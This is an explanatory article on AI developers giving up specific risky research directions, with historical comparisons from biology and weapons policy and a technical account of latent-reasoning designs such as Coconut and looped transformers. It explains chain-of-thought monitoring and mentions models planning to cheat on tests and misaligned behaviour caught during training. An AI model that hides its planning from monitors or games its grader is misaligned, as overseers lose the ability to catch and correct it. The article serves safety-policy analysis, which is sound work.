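# Giving up specific AI research directions for safety, and how this differs from a general pause

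## What does it mean to give up a research direction for safety?

Selective abstention is an AI developer's decision not to pursue a specific line of research because it would make the developer's models more capable but less safe, while continuing the rest of its work. The developers who could do this are mainly frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can improve a model in many ways, including more computing power, better data, new designs and new training methods. Most of these barely affect people's ability to see what the model is doing and correct it. The candidates for abstention are the few that may reduce that ability.

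The research direction that researchers most often discuss giving up is having models reason in their internal numbers, where nobody can read the reasoning, instead of in written text. Knowing roughly how a language model gets from a question to an answer helps explain what a developer would lose by giving this up and why anyone would ask them to.

### From a question to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer does a limited amount of calculation and passes its result to the next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and normally produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again.

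What the layers calculate depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the numbers so that the right token becomes a little more likely. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely to happen again. (Whatever scored well may not be what the developer had in mind, which is one reason to want to watch the model at work.)

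A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry a calculation only so far in one forward pass. Researchers call this limit depth. Even frontier models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass, as the journalist Shakeel Hashim explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

Suppose a calculation starts with 7, multiplies it by 8, subtracts 6, multiplies by 3, adds 14, and divides by 4. Done in that order, each step needs the result of the one before, so a machine can't do them in parallel. A toy model with three layers, each able to do one operation, would reach 56, then 50, then 150 in a single forward pass, with two operations left. If it had to answer at that point, it could only guess. But if it writes down 150, the next forward pass can start from that number, add 14 to get 164, and divide by 4 to get 41. The same three layers have then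 done five steps, and they could do five hundred if the model kept writing down intermediate results. Real models have many more layers and divide the work less neatly among them, but they run into the same kind of limit.

The text that a model writes on the way to its answer is its chain of thought. Hashim credits the technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the past two years. As a side effect, it also lets people check the model's intermediate steps. Someone checking the toy model's work can see the 150, and if the model had written 140 instead, they would know roughly where the mistake lay. Similarly, a model that is about to cheat on a test may write out its plan, and a monitor (a person or another AI model) can read the plan and raise an alarm. OpenAI reported in 2025 that this kind of monitoring had helped it catch misaligned behaviour while it was training a new model.

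Chains of thought are not a complete record of what happens inside a model, as Hashim cautions. In the toy example, the model never wrote down the 56 or the 50. How much a chain of thought leaves out depends partly on the model's design. With six layers, the toy model could do the whole sum in one pass and write only "41". It would be more capable for each token it writes, but the monitor would lose its only intermediate result.

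### The parts of the definition

Selective abstention first requires a specific method that an engineer could recognise. For example, a developer might promise not to let a model pass its internal numbers from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into text. A general promise to develop AI carefully doesn't qualify, because it rules out no particular method. A developer who gives up a method can still pursue the same goal, such as a model that is just as good at mathematics, and spend heavily on reaching it another way.

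The method must also offer a gain in capability, or there is nothing to give up. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that many machines go unbuilt simply because they are worthless, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. Nobody needs to promise not to build such machines. The gain can be a higher score or the same performance from a smaller and cheaper model, which may matter just as much to a company.

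A developer cannot choose how much it would gain from a research direction it gives up. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem of building AI safely into technical facts set by nature and the competence with which people respond to them. He lists among the technical facts how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping its models' reasoning legible to humans. If the loss is small, a company might keep the reasoning legible out of ordinary prudence, but a large loss will put it at a disadvantage with every new model.

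Giving up a research direction for safety only makes sense if the method makes a model harder to oversee or correct than an equally capable model that developers could build another way. Nearly any gain in capability brings some danger, since a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If that danger were enough to qualify, every productive line of research would be a candidate, and selective abstention would become a general halt. The comparison can be hard to make in practice because the other model may not exist yet.

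Finally, giving up a research direction requires a decision. A company that lacks the money for a line of research, or never thought of it, is not abstaining. The decision need not be permanent. A developer could stay away from unreadable reasoning until its tools for examining a model's internal numbers are good enough to replace what the chain of thought now provides. Other work continues, including work on capability, so selective abstention gives up much less than stopping would. But the dangers of capable AI in general also keep growing at roughly their old rate.

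### How it differs from other kinds of restraint

A general pause slows or stops frontier AI development as a whole, whatever the method, while abstention gives up only particular methods. The two differ in scope, and either can involve one developer or all of them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause by a single company, which would stop all its frontier training runs and perhaps its small-scale capability research, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume training if no one else followed. Every developer in the world could also agree to abstain from one method while developing all the others as fast as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slowing the rate at which models improve, which is a form of general restraint but stops short of a pause.

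Under a threshold promise, a developer continues its work until some test or review shows danger, and then stops. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Alek Westover, 2026) describes a version popular in the industry. Before a company releases a model, it must persuade outside auditors that the model is harmless and will stay under human control. If it fails to persuade them, it stops development until it has answered their objections. This kind of promise depends on a judgment about a particular model, whereas selective abstention requires no such judgment and can apply even if the model is never built.

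Westover thinks the threshold approach is poor for now, partly because it resembles driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, and partly because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Giving up a method in advance avoids both problems, at least for the danger that method brings. But the developer has to judge the method early, with little evidence, and may give up something harmless. A developer who commits to a threshold instead can wait for better evidence, but it may come too late.

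Withholding a finished model from the public is a weaker measure than it sounds, because the research is already done and the company can still use the model itself, including for further AI research. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used a chart from the evaluation group METR to find that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models scored on average about five points higher than its public ones on a capability index. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent theft of the underlying ideas. Westover notes that bad actors could steal and misuse a company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company never built a dangerous model with them. Giving up the research avoids this risk because the company never makes those discoveries.

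Keeping results unpublished also leaves the research running. Grace cites the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who in the 1940s arranged to keep nuclear results unpublished so that they would not help Germany. The research itself continued. Similarly, a company could keep a risky training method secret while still using it, but the secrecy would not make its own models easier to oversee.

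### Steering as well as stopping

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives the fullest account of where such decisions fit. He argues that safe AI development depends on three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how risky a given kind of development is. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

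In a simple model, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates both, and capability restraint keeps the frontier from moving beyond the range.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an expedition into a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave and gives off poison gas when anything touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a rather weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). Capability restraint is their ability to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them. Selective abstention corresponds to an option Carlsmith adds in a footnote, which is to walk around the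 slimy patches.

The simplest version of Carlsmith's model can't represent giving up a research direction, because it puts AI capability on a single scale, where one can only go forward or stop. Carlsmith says that the model extends to many dimensions, where the task is to avoid unsafe regions. He also mentions, as a complication he has left out, that a developer who can reach some level of capability safely may still choose an unsafe way of getting there. Giving up the unsafe method would help in that case, because the developer needs to take the safe route it already has, rather than do more safety research or accept a lower limit on capability.

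In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "red-lighting" for halting further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next steps once they are safe enough. Much of the debate about slowing AI concerns when to halt progress and who should be able to let it resume. But Carlsmith writes that restraint "can also be about actively steering". His example is a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead, in the hope that tools could deliver much of what people wanted from the more dangerous systems.

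Aguirre's proposal excludes a whole kind of system, so it asks for more than giving up one training method or design. Carlsmith's reservations about it still apply to these narrower proposals. He suspects that the trade-offs will be more severe than advocates of such strategies tend to hope. He also regards a focus on tool AI as a temporary stage, because a permanent restriction is hard to sustain and permanently forgoing the main benefits of advanced AI could itself be a catastrophe. Giving up a single method would rarely mean losing that much, but the loss could still be large if the method turned out to be the only practical route to some important ability. Anyone proposing abstention ought to say what would happen in that case.

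### Where the idea came from

People were arguing about giving up dangerous research well before today's language models existed. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried that engineered organisms or tiny machines could copy themselves and spread out of anyone's control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He considered colonising space and building defensive shields, but rejected both as undesirable or unachievable. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

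Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. By his account, the country reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so it would be safer if it never did the work. He expected relinquishment to be difficult to verify, especially when the forbidden activity was hard to tell from legitimate activity. This is a problem for AI, where the same engineers may use the same computers to work on both forbidden and permitted methods.

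Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. Joy's proposal was open to this objection because it covered whole fields, and a field with thousands of commercial uses is much harder to give up than a single technique within it.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted much of the inevitability argument, writing that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential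 technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Joy's proposal seems to fail if the dangerous technology arrives anyway, whereas Bostrom's may succeed by delaying it a few years, if defences arrive in the meantime. A developer would be following Bostrom's logic if it held off on building models whose reasoning people can't read while researchers learn to interpret models' internal numbers.

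This logic depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous. Michael Nielsen (2024) shows in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that this is hard to judge. Many analysts thought that President Reagan's proposed missile shield, though seemingly defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom himself put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on his 2002 list of technologies especially worth promoting because he thought it would help with other risks, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. Considering one method at a time narrows the question but still requires a forecast.

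Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. A technology's commercial potential can also change. Opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

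Grace's 2022 essay argued for considering slowing down AI at a time when, in her experience, people worried about extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea. She used "slowing down dangerous AI" to cover several possibilities. Progress in general could slow, for instance because funding fell. Effort could shift from riskier work to other projects. Or researchers could halt whole categories of work until they were strongly confident it was safe, which for some systems might never happen. Selective abstention is a narrow form of the last option, and it usually involves some shift in effort too, because the researchers move to other work.

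Grace argued against the view that technology follows a fixed path by listing valuable things that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, among them human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. Not all of her examples make restraint look wise. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list supports her claim that restraint is commonplace, even where the caution is "probably-excessive", but it doesn't show that people restrain the right things. Her priorities have since hardened, and *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop too much.

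Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is the entry on her 2022 list closest to selective abstention. In the 1970s the biologists developing it organised a moratorium on their own work, then replaced the moratorium with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments and let the rest of the field continue.

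## Have scientists given up lines of research before, and did it last?

Scientists and governments have given up lines of research several times, with different results. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium, but it lasted only seven months. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and has not returned to them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly built the largest such programme in history. In the 1980s, thousands of scientists refused money for missile defence research, but the programme went ahead.

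### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists who joined DNA from different organisms usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Nobody knew what would happen if an altered strain got out. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. Eleven people signed the letter, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

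One type of experiment would build plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar self-copying DNA. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully, and it did not restrict the rest of the field. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen.

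Nobody had the authority to enforce the moratorium, but the field was small, and scientists had little to gain from a forbidden experiment they couldn't publish. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

Berg's committee had planned from the start to hand the question to a conference, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, or 134 by the count in Time's *Doomsday*. They ended the moratorium and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

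The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Checking compliance relied on local committees and researchers' honesty. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, but the public learned what had happened only months later, from a journalist.

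NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. The feared accidents had not happened, and experiments on the hazards had been reassuring. The technique had also become valuable. It had no practical application when the conference organisers wrote their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), though they expected significant ones. Three years later, scientists working with the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin. It is hard to say how much the safety evidence and the technique's value each mattered, because both favoured relaxing the rules.

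### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He added toxins to the ban a few months later. Defensive work, such as developing vaccines, could continue. The military lost little, because it already had nuclear weapons and many officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle.

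The army destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small store of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, and this came to light in 1975. Otherwise the renunciation seems to have held for more than half a century, though people have disagreed about what counts as defence. In 2001, the New York Times reported that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Some arms-control experts thought this broke the treaty.

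The treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, so the same bacteria in the same fermenter could be legal or illegal depending on what the owner intended. The convention also had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its bioweapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

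Joy took the American decision as the model for relinquishment, but the Soviet reaction makes it a less encouraging one. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet scientists had never believed the Americans had stopped. The United States had kept its promise almost completely but gained little trust, because it couldn't prove that it wasn't cheating. An AI company that quietly gives up a method could have the same trouble with its competitors.

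### Refusing "Star Wars" money

Most of Berg's field went along with his committee, but the scientists who opposed President Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, were trying to stop something their government badly wanted. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. They thought a shield able to protect the population was technically out of reach, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

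People who signed the pledge gave up one source of money, but they could go on studying the same subject, such as lasers, with grants from elsewhere. The organisers couldn't enforce the pledge, although colleagues would often have known who was paying for a project. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's top twenty physics departments.

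The boycott of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative did little to stop the work. The programme's university office still received thousands of applications, and most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors. The government spent roughly $30 billion before the Clinton administration renamed the programme and gave it more modest goals in 1993. The boycott may have helped persuade Congress to grant less than Reagan asked for, but the programme also lost support for other reasons. The American Physical Society published a discouraging technical study of beam weapons in 1987, and the Soviet Union collapsed four years later.

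### The pause on virus experiments, 2014–2017

A government that pays for research can stop it more easily than a group of scientists can. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium that lasted about a year. In 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities.

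The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory tract. Scientists could still study and test naturally occurring strains. Officials asked privately funded researchers to stop too, but couldn't make them.

NIH reviewed its grants and halted 21 projects, then let about ten resume. One objection to the halt was that researchers needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines against it. Adapting a virus to a new host can also make it more dangerous.

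NIH also had to rely on what researchers expected to happen. In 2016 its staff asked whether the pause applied to a grant that funded the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance's work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that its altered viruses were unlikely to be more dangerous. NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if one grew more than ten times better than the original. People have argued bitterly ever since about whether that was the right decision.

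NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and the government replaced it with a case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through the review. After the Covid pandemic, the debate about laboratory accidents resumed much more intensely, and in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is far broader than the 2014 pause, covering any biological agent rather than three kinds of virus. Agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as increased transmissibility, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and each year a review body may audit up to a quarter of those declared to fall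 outside it. Researchers or institutions that falsely deny that a proposal is covered can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. The policy still doesn't cover privately funded research, although universities and other institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind.

The ban's breadth has drawbacks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the dispute over the policy, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told the article's reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a strategist at the American Society for Microbiology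 argues that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

### Mirror bacteria

The 2026 policy also covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. It might function well, but immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules and could fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either.

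Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the 38 authors had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria one day. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before changing her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

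They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones engineered to die outside the laboratory, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They argued that once such a weakened organism existed, someone could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They also wanted to stop people making a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on other mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue.

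The scientists thought the world would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for large-scale digging.

So far, scientists seem to be heeding the call not to create mirror organisms. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus found no group known to be building one, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders now refuse to support such work. Britain's main public funder has only added it to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The American policy bars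 federal money for creating mirror organisms, but Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against creating them. A policy group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, with a co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still working on its recommendations in June.

Some scientists think this is too early. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Zhu and others have argued against a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might make one in ten to thirty years.

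The promise not to make mirror bacteria is easy to keep for now because no laboratory is close to making one, so it has not yet been tested. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect that some scientists may still try, perhaps because they don't believe the warnings or think they can control the risks. There may be few early signs of such work, so they want monitoring and verification, and early talks with China.

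### What might explain the differences

A promise might be more likely to last if it is narrowly defined, if the research has little commercial value, if few people can do the research, or if others would notice a violation. The five cases differ on all of these.

| Case | Narrow definition? | Commercial value | Who could do the work | Would others notice a violation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
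| Recombinant DNA | Yes | None yet, much expected | A small research community | Yes, on publication | Everyone complied; safety rules took over after seven months |
| Biological weapons | No, it depends on purpose | None, and disputed military value | A few states | Rarely | The US largely complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| "Star Wars" money | Yes, one funding source | Large contracts | Thousands of scientists and many firms | Often | Others did the work |
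| Virus experiments | Partly | Little | Specialist laboratories | Only if researchers reported honestly | Three years, then case reviews, then a wider ban |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Little | Nobody yet | Perhaps too late | No known attempt since the call |

A narrow definition makes a promise easier to keep, but doesn't seem to make it last. Berg and his colleagues described two types of experiment precisely and wanted the deferral to be temporary. The American renunciation of biological weapons depends on a blurry line between attack and defence, and it has lasted more than fifty years. Precision does reduce the burden on other research. The tuberculosis researchers affected by the present American policy would probably prefer the 2014 wording. At a 2026 panel on mirror biology, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping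 global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). But a definition can also leave out what matters, as the Star Wars pledge did by covering only who paid for the work.

Low commercial value fits the record better. None of these promises held for long against strong commercial pressure, and the recombinant DNA rules loosened as an industry grew around the technique. Still, people can disagree about what something is worth. American officials thought germ weapons weren't worth having, while Soviet officials looked at much the same science and built an enormous programme.

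The Soviet case also shows that having few capable actors isn't enough to prevent cheating, since there were only two and one of them cheated. The number of capable actors matters more for whether the research stops. Refusals by half of the country's best physicists had little effect because the other half, and the whole defence industry, could still take the contracts.

Visibility probably explains the contrast between the biologists of 1974, who gained from their work by publishing it, and the Soviet military, which gained by keeping its work secret. But visibility helps only if others notice a violation before it does the damage. In 2015, scientists at an international summit agreed that it would be irresponsible to make genetically edited babies before settling questions of safety and consent. The biophysicist He Jiankui did it anyway, and most of the world found out in 2018, after twin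 girls had been born. Kalra and colleagues warn that containing mirror life might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

The table leaves out whether the people giving something up had another way to reach their goal. The United States had nuclear weapons, and drug chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Flu researchers often said they had no good substitute for their experiments, and their restraint was the most contested. This explanation seems to fit at least as well as the others, but with five explanations for only five cases, at least one was likely to fit by chance.

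These are also the cases that people remember, which makes them a biased sample. A pledge that forty people signed and then forgot leaves little trace, and so does a dangerous idea that a laboratory head drops. A well-hidden violation makes a failure look like a success. The Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success if nobody had defected and the Soviet Union had survived. People also tend to forget the awkward parts of the famous cases. When Szilard first asked other physicists to keep their nuclear results secret, in 1939, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published, and the secrecy took hold only later. A success rate calculated from this list would therefore not be a reliable guide to AI.

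### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI companies have much more to gain by breaking a promise than most of these scientists did. A method that makes a model better or cheaper can bring in money within months. A company can also use the method without publishing it, so its situation is closer to the Soviet military's than to that of the biologists in 1974. Some AI companies have already dropped other kinds of safety promises.

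Biologists also depended heavily on public money, so a handful of funders could stop a project by refusing to pay for it. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Even the 2026 American policy, by far the strictest of the biological measures discussed here, doesn't ban privately funded work. A government would need some power other than withholding grants to stop an AI company from using a particular method.

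The biologists also had time to wait, because bacteria did not become more dangerous while Berg's colleagues worked out how to contain them, and seven months was a short time in their field. In AI, several new models can appear in seven months, made more capable by methods that nobody has given up. Evidence that a technique is harmless in one model may not hold for the next. A model's reasoning can also become harder to read a little at a time, without a clear threshold like the creation of a living mirror bacterium.

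In some ways, giving up a line of research is easier in AI than in biology. Training a frontier model takes data centres that only a few companies can afford, while a university laboratory could do recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. A company that breaks its promise can also withdraw the model and train another without the forbidden method, at least until models are capable enough to prevent this. By contrast, nobody could retrieve a mirror bacterium that had got into the soil. An occasional breach might therefore be tolerable in AI, as Bostrom thought it was with ozone-destroying chemicals.

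## Why are developers asked not to build models that reason without readable text?

For now, a model's written reasoning is the easiest place to catch it planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs let a model reason in its internal numbers instead, which researchers call latent reasoning. Critics want developers to give up these designs because they could let a model plan at length without leaving anything to read. The published versions are much smaller than frontier models, and their gains so far are mixed. Giving them up would only partly keep reasoning readable, because better pretraining lets ordinary models do more of their thinking before they write anything.

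### Why ordinary models have to write things down

The toy model with three layers wrote down 150 because it had run out of layers and had to continue the calculation in the next forward pass. Ordinary models keep their internal numbers from earlier passes, and later passes can use them, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. If a result first appears in the top layer, the bottom layers can't use it in the next pass, where the calculation would have to continue. The model therefore has to write the result as a token and read it as new input.

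Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which work in this way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point. Writing meaningless tokens doesn't remove this limit. Models that produce a row of dots before answering do better on problems that split into many parallel parts, but the dots don't carry results back to the bottom layer.

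Text also carries much less information than a model's internal state. In the model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, each token is one of 65,536 possibilities, or 16 bits of information. The internal state behind that token has 5,280 numbers, or 84,480 bits at 16-bit precision. The model can't be making good use of all those bits, but much of the information it does use is lost when it produces a token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) add that most words in a chain of thought only keep the prose fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends nearly the same amount of computation on each.

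### Coconut: feeding internal states back in

Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, called their method Coconut, for Chain of Continuous Thought. It skips the step that turns the final internal state into a token and feeds the state itself into the first layer as the next input. The toy model could then pass 150 back to its first layer as a number, add 14, divide by 4 and write "41" without writing anything first.

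The team first trained the model on ordinary examples of written reasoning. At each later stage, they replaced one more written step, starting from the beginning, with latent steps. They scored the model on how well it predicted the remaining text. The training did not require the latent steps to match the sentences they replaced, so the model could reach the answer in some other way.

The main test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle lists statements about which things belong to which categories, and the model has to find a path of up to six steps through them. A model that reasoned in text often took a wrong branch early and then invented a connection. Coconut improved as more of its steps became latent. In the paper's original version, Coconut solved 97% of the puzzles using about 14 tokens each, while written reasoning solved 77.5%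 using about 49.

Coconut's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were less impressive. It got 34.1% right, well above the 16.5% of a model that answered immediately but below the 42.9% of a model that reasoned in text.

Hao and colleagues think Coconut did well on the puzzles because a latent step can represent several possible next moves at once, whereas a written step has to specify one. When they interrupted the latent reasoning and made the model continue in text, they found signs that it had been evaluating several branches and gradually dropping the bad ones. But they also tested a method that deletes written steps in the same gradual way without replacing them, and it did about as well on the puzzles, so the latent steps may not account for all of Coconut's success.

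Coconut is awkward to train because each latent step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps can't all run in parallel. Researchers have since reproduced it on bigger models, but the largest in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), far fewer than frontier models have.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer outputs tokens as usual but runs some of its layers several times before each one. With looping, the toy model would run its three layers twice, compute 41 and output it.

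Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the text into internal numbers, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. With *r* loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2, so the eight layers reach a depth of 132 with 32 loops. The loop also receives the original input on every round, which keeps the calculation tied to the question. The team varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

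The model's performance on reasoning tests rose with more loops, "sometimes dramatically", up to the amount of computing that an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model would use, though it was not necessarily as good as a model of that size. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that scores on a test of everyday common sense stopped improving after about eight loops, while maths and programming benefited from more.

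Loops don't lengthen the text that a model has to keep consulting, an advantage over written reasoning that appears in the comparison of methods in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026). But they aren't free. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds delay and that the model normally has to store a separate set of intermediate results for each one. Its subtitle recommends looping only once. The other recent designs that Raschka describes also use few passes:

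| Model | Looped layers | Passes | What its developers found or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, 3.5 billion parameters | 4 of 8 | 32 on average in training | Reasoning improves with more passes |
| Nanbeige4.2, 3 billion | All 22 | 2 | A third pass added little, slowed training and made it less stable |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6 billion | All 48 | 4 | Designed to stop early on easy tokens, though the released code always runs all four |
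| SMELT, up to 54 billion | The middle half | 2 | Needs about 6.8–18% less training computation for the same quality of prediction |

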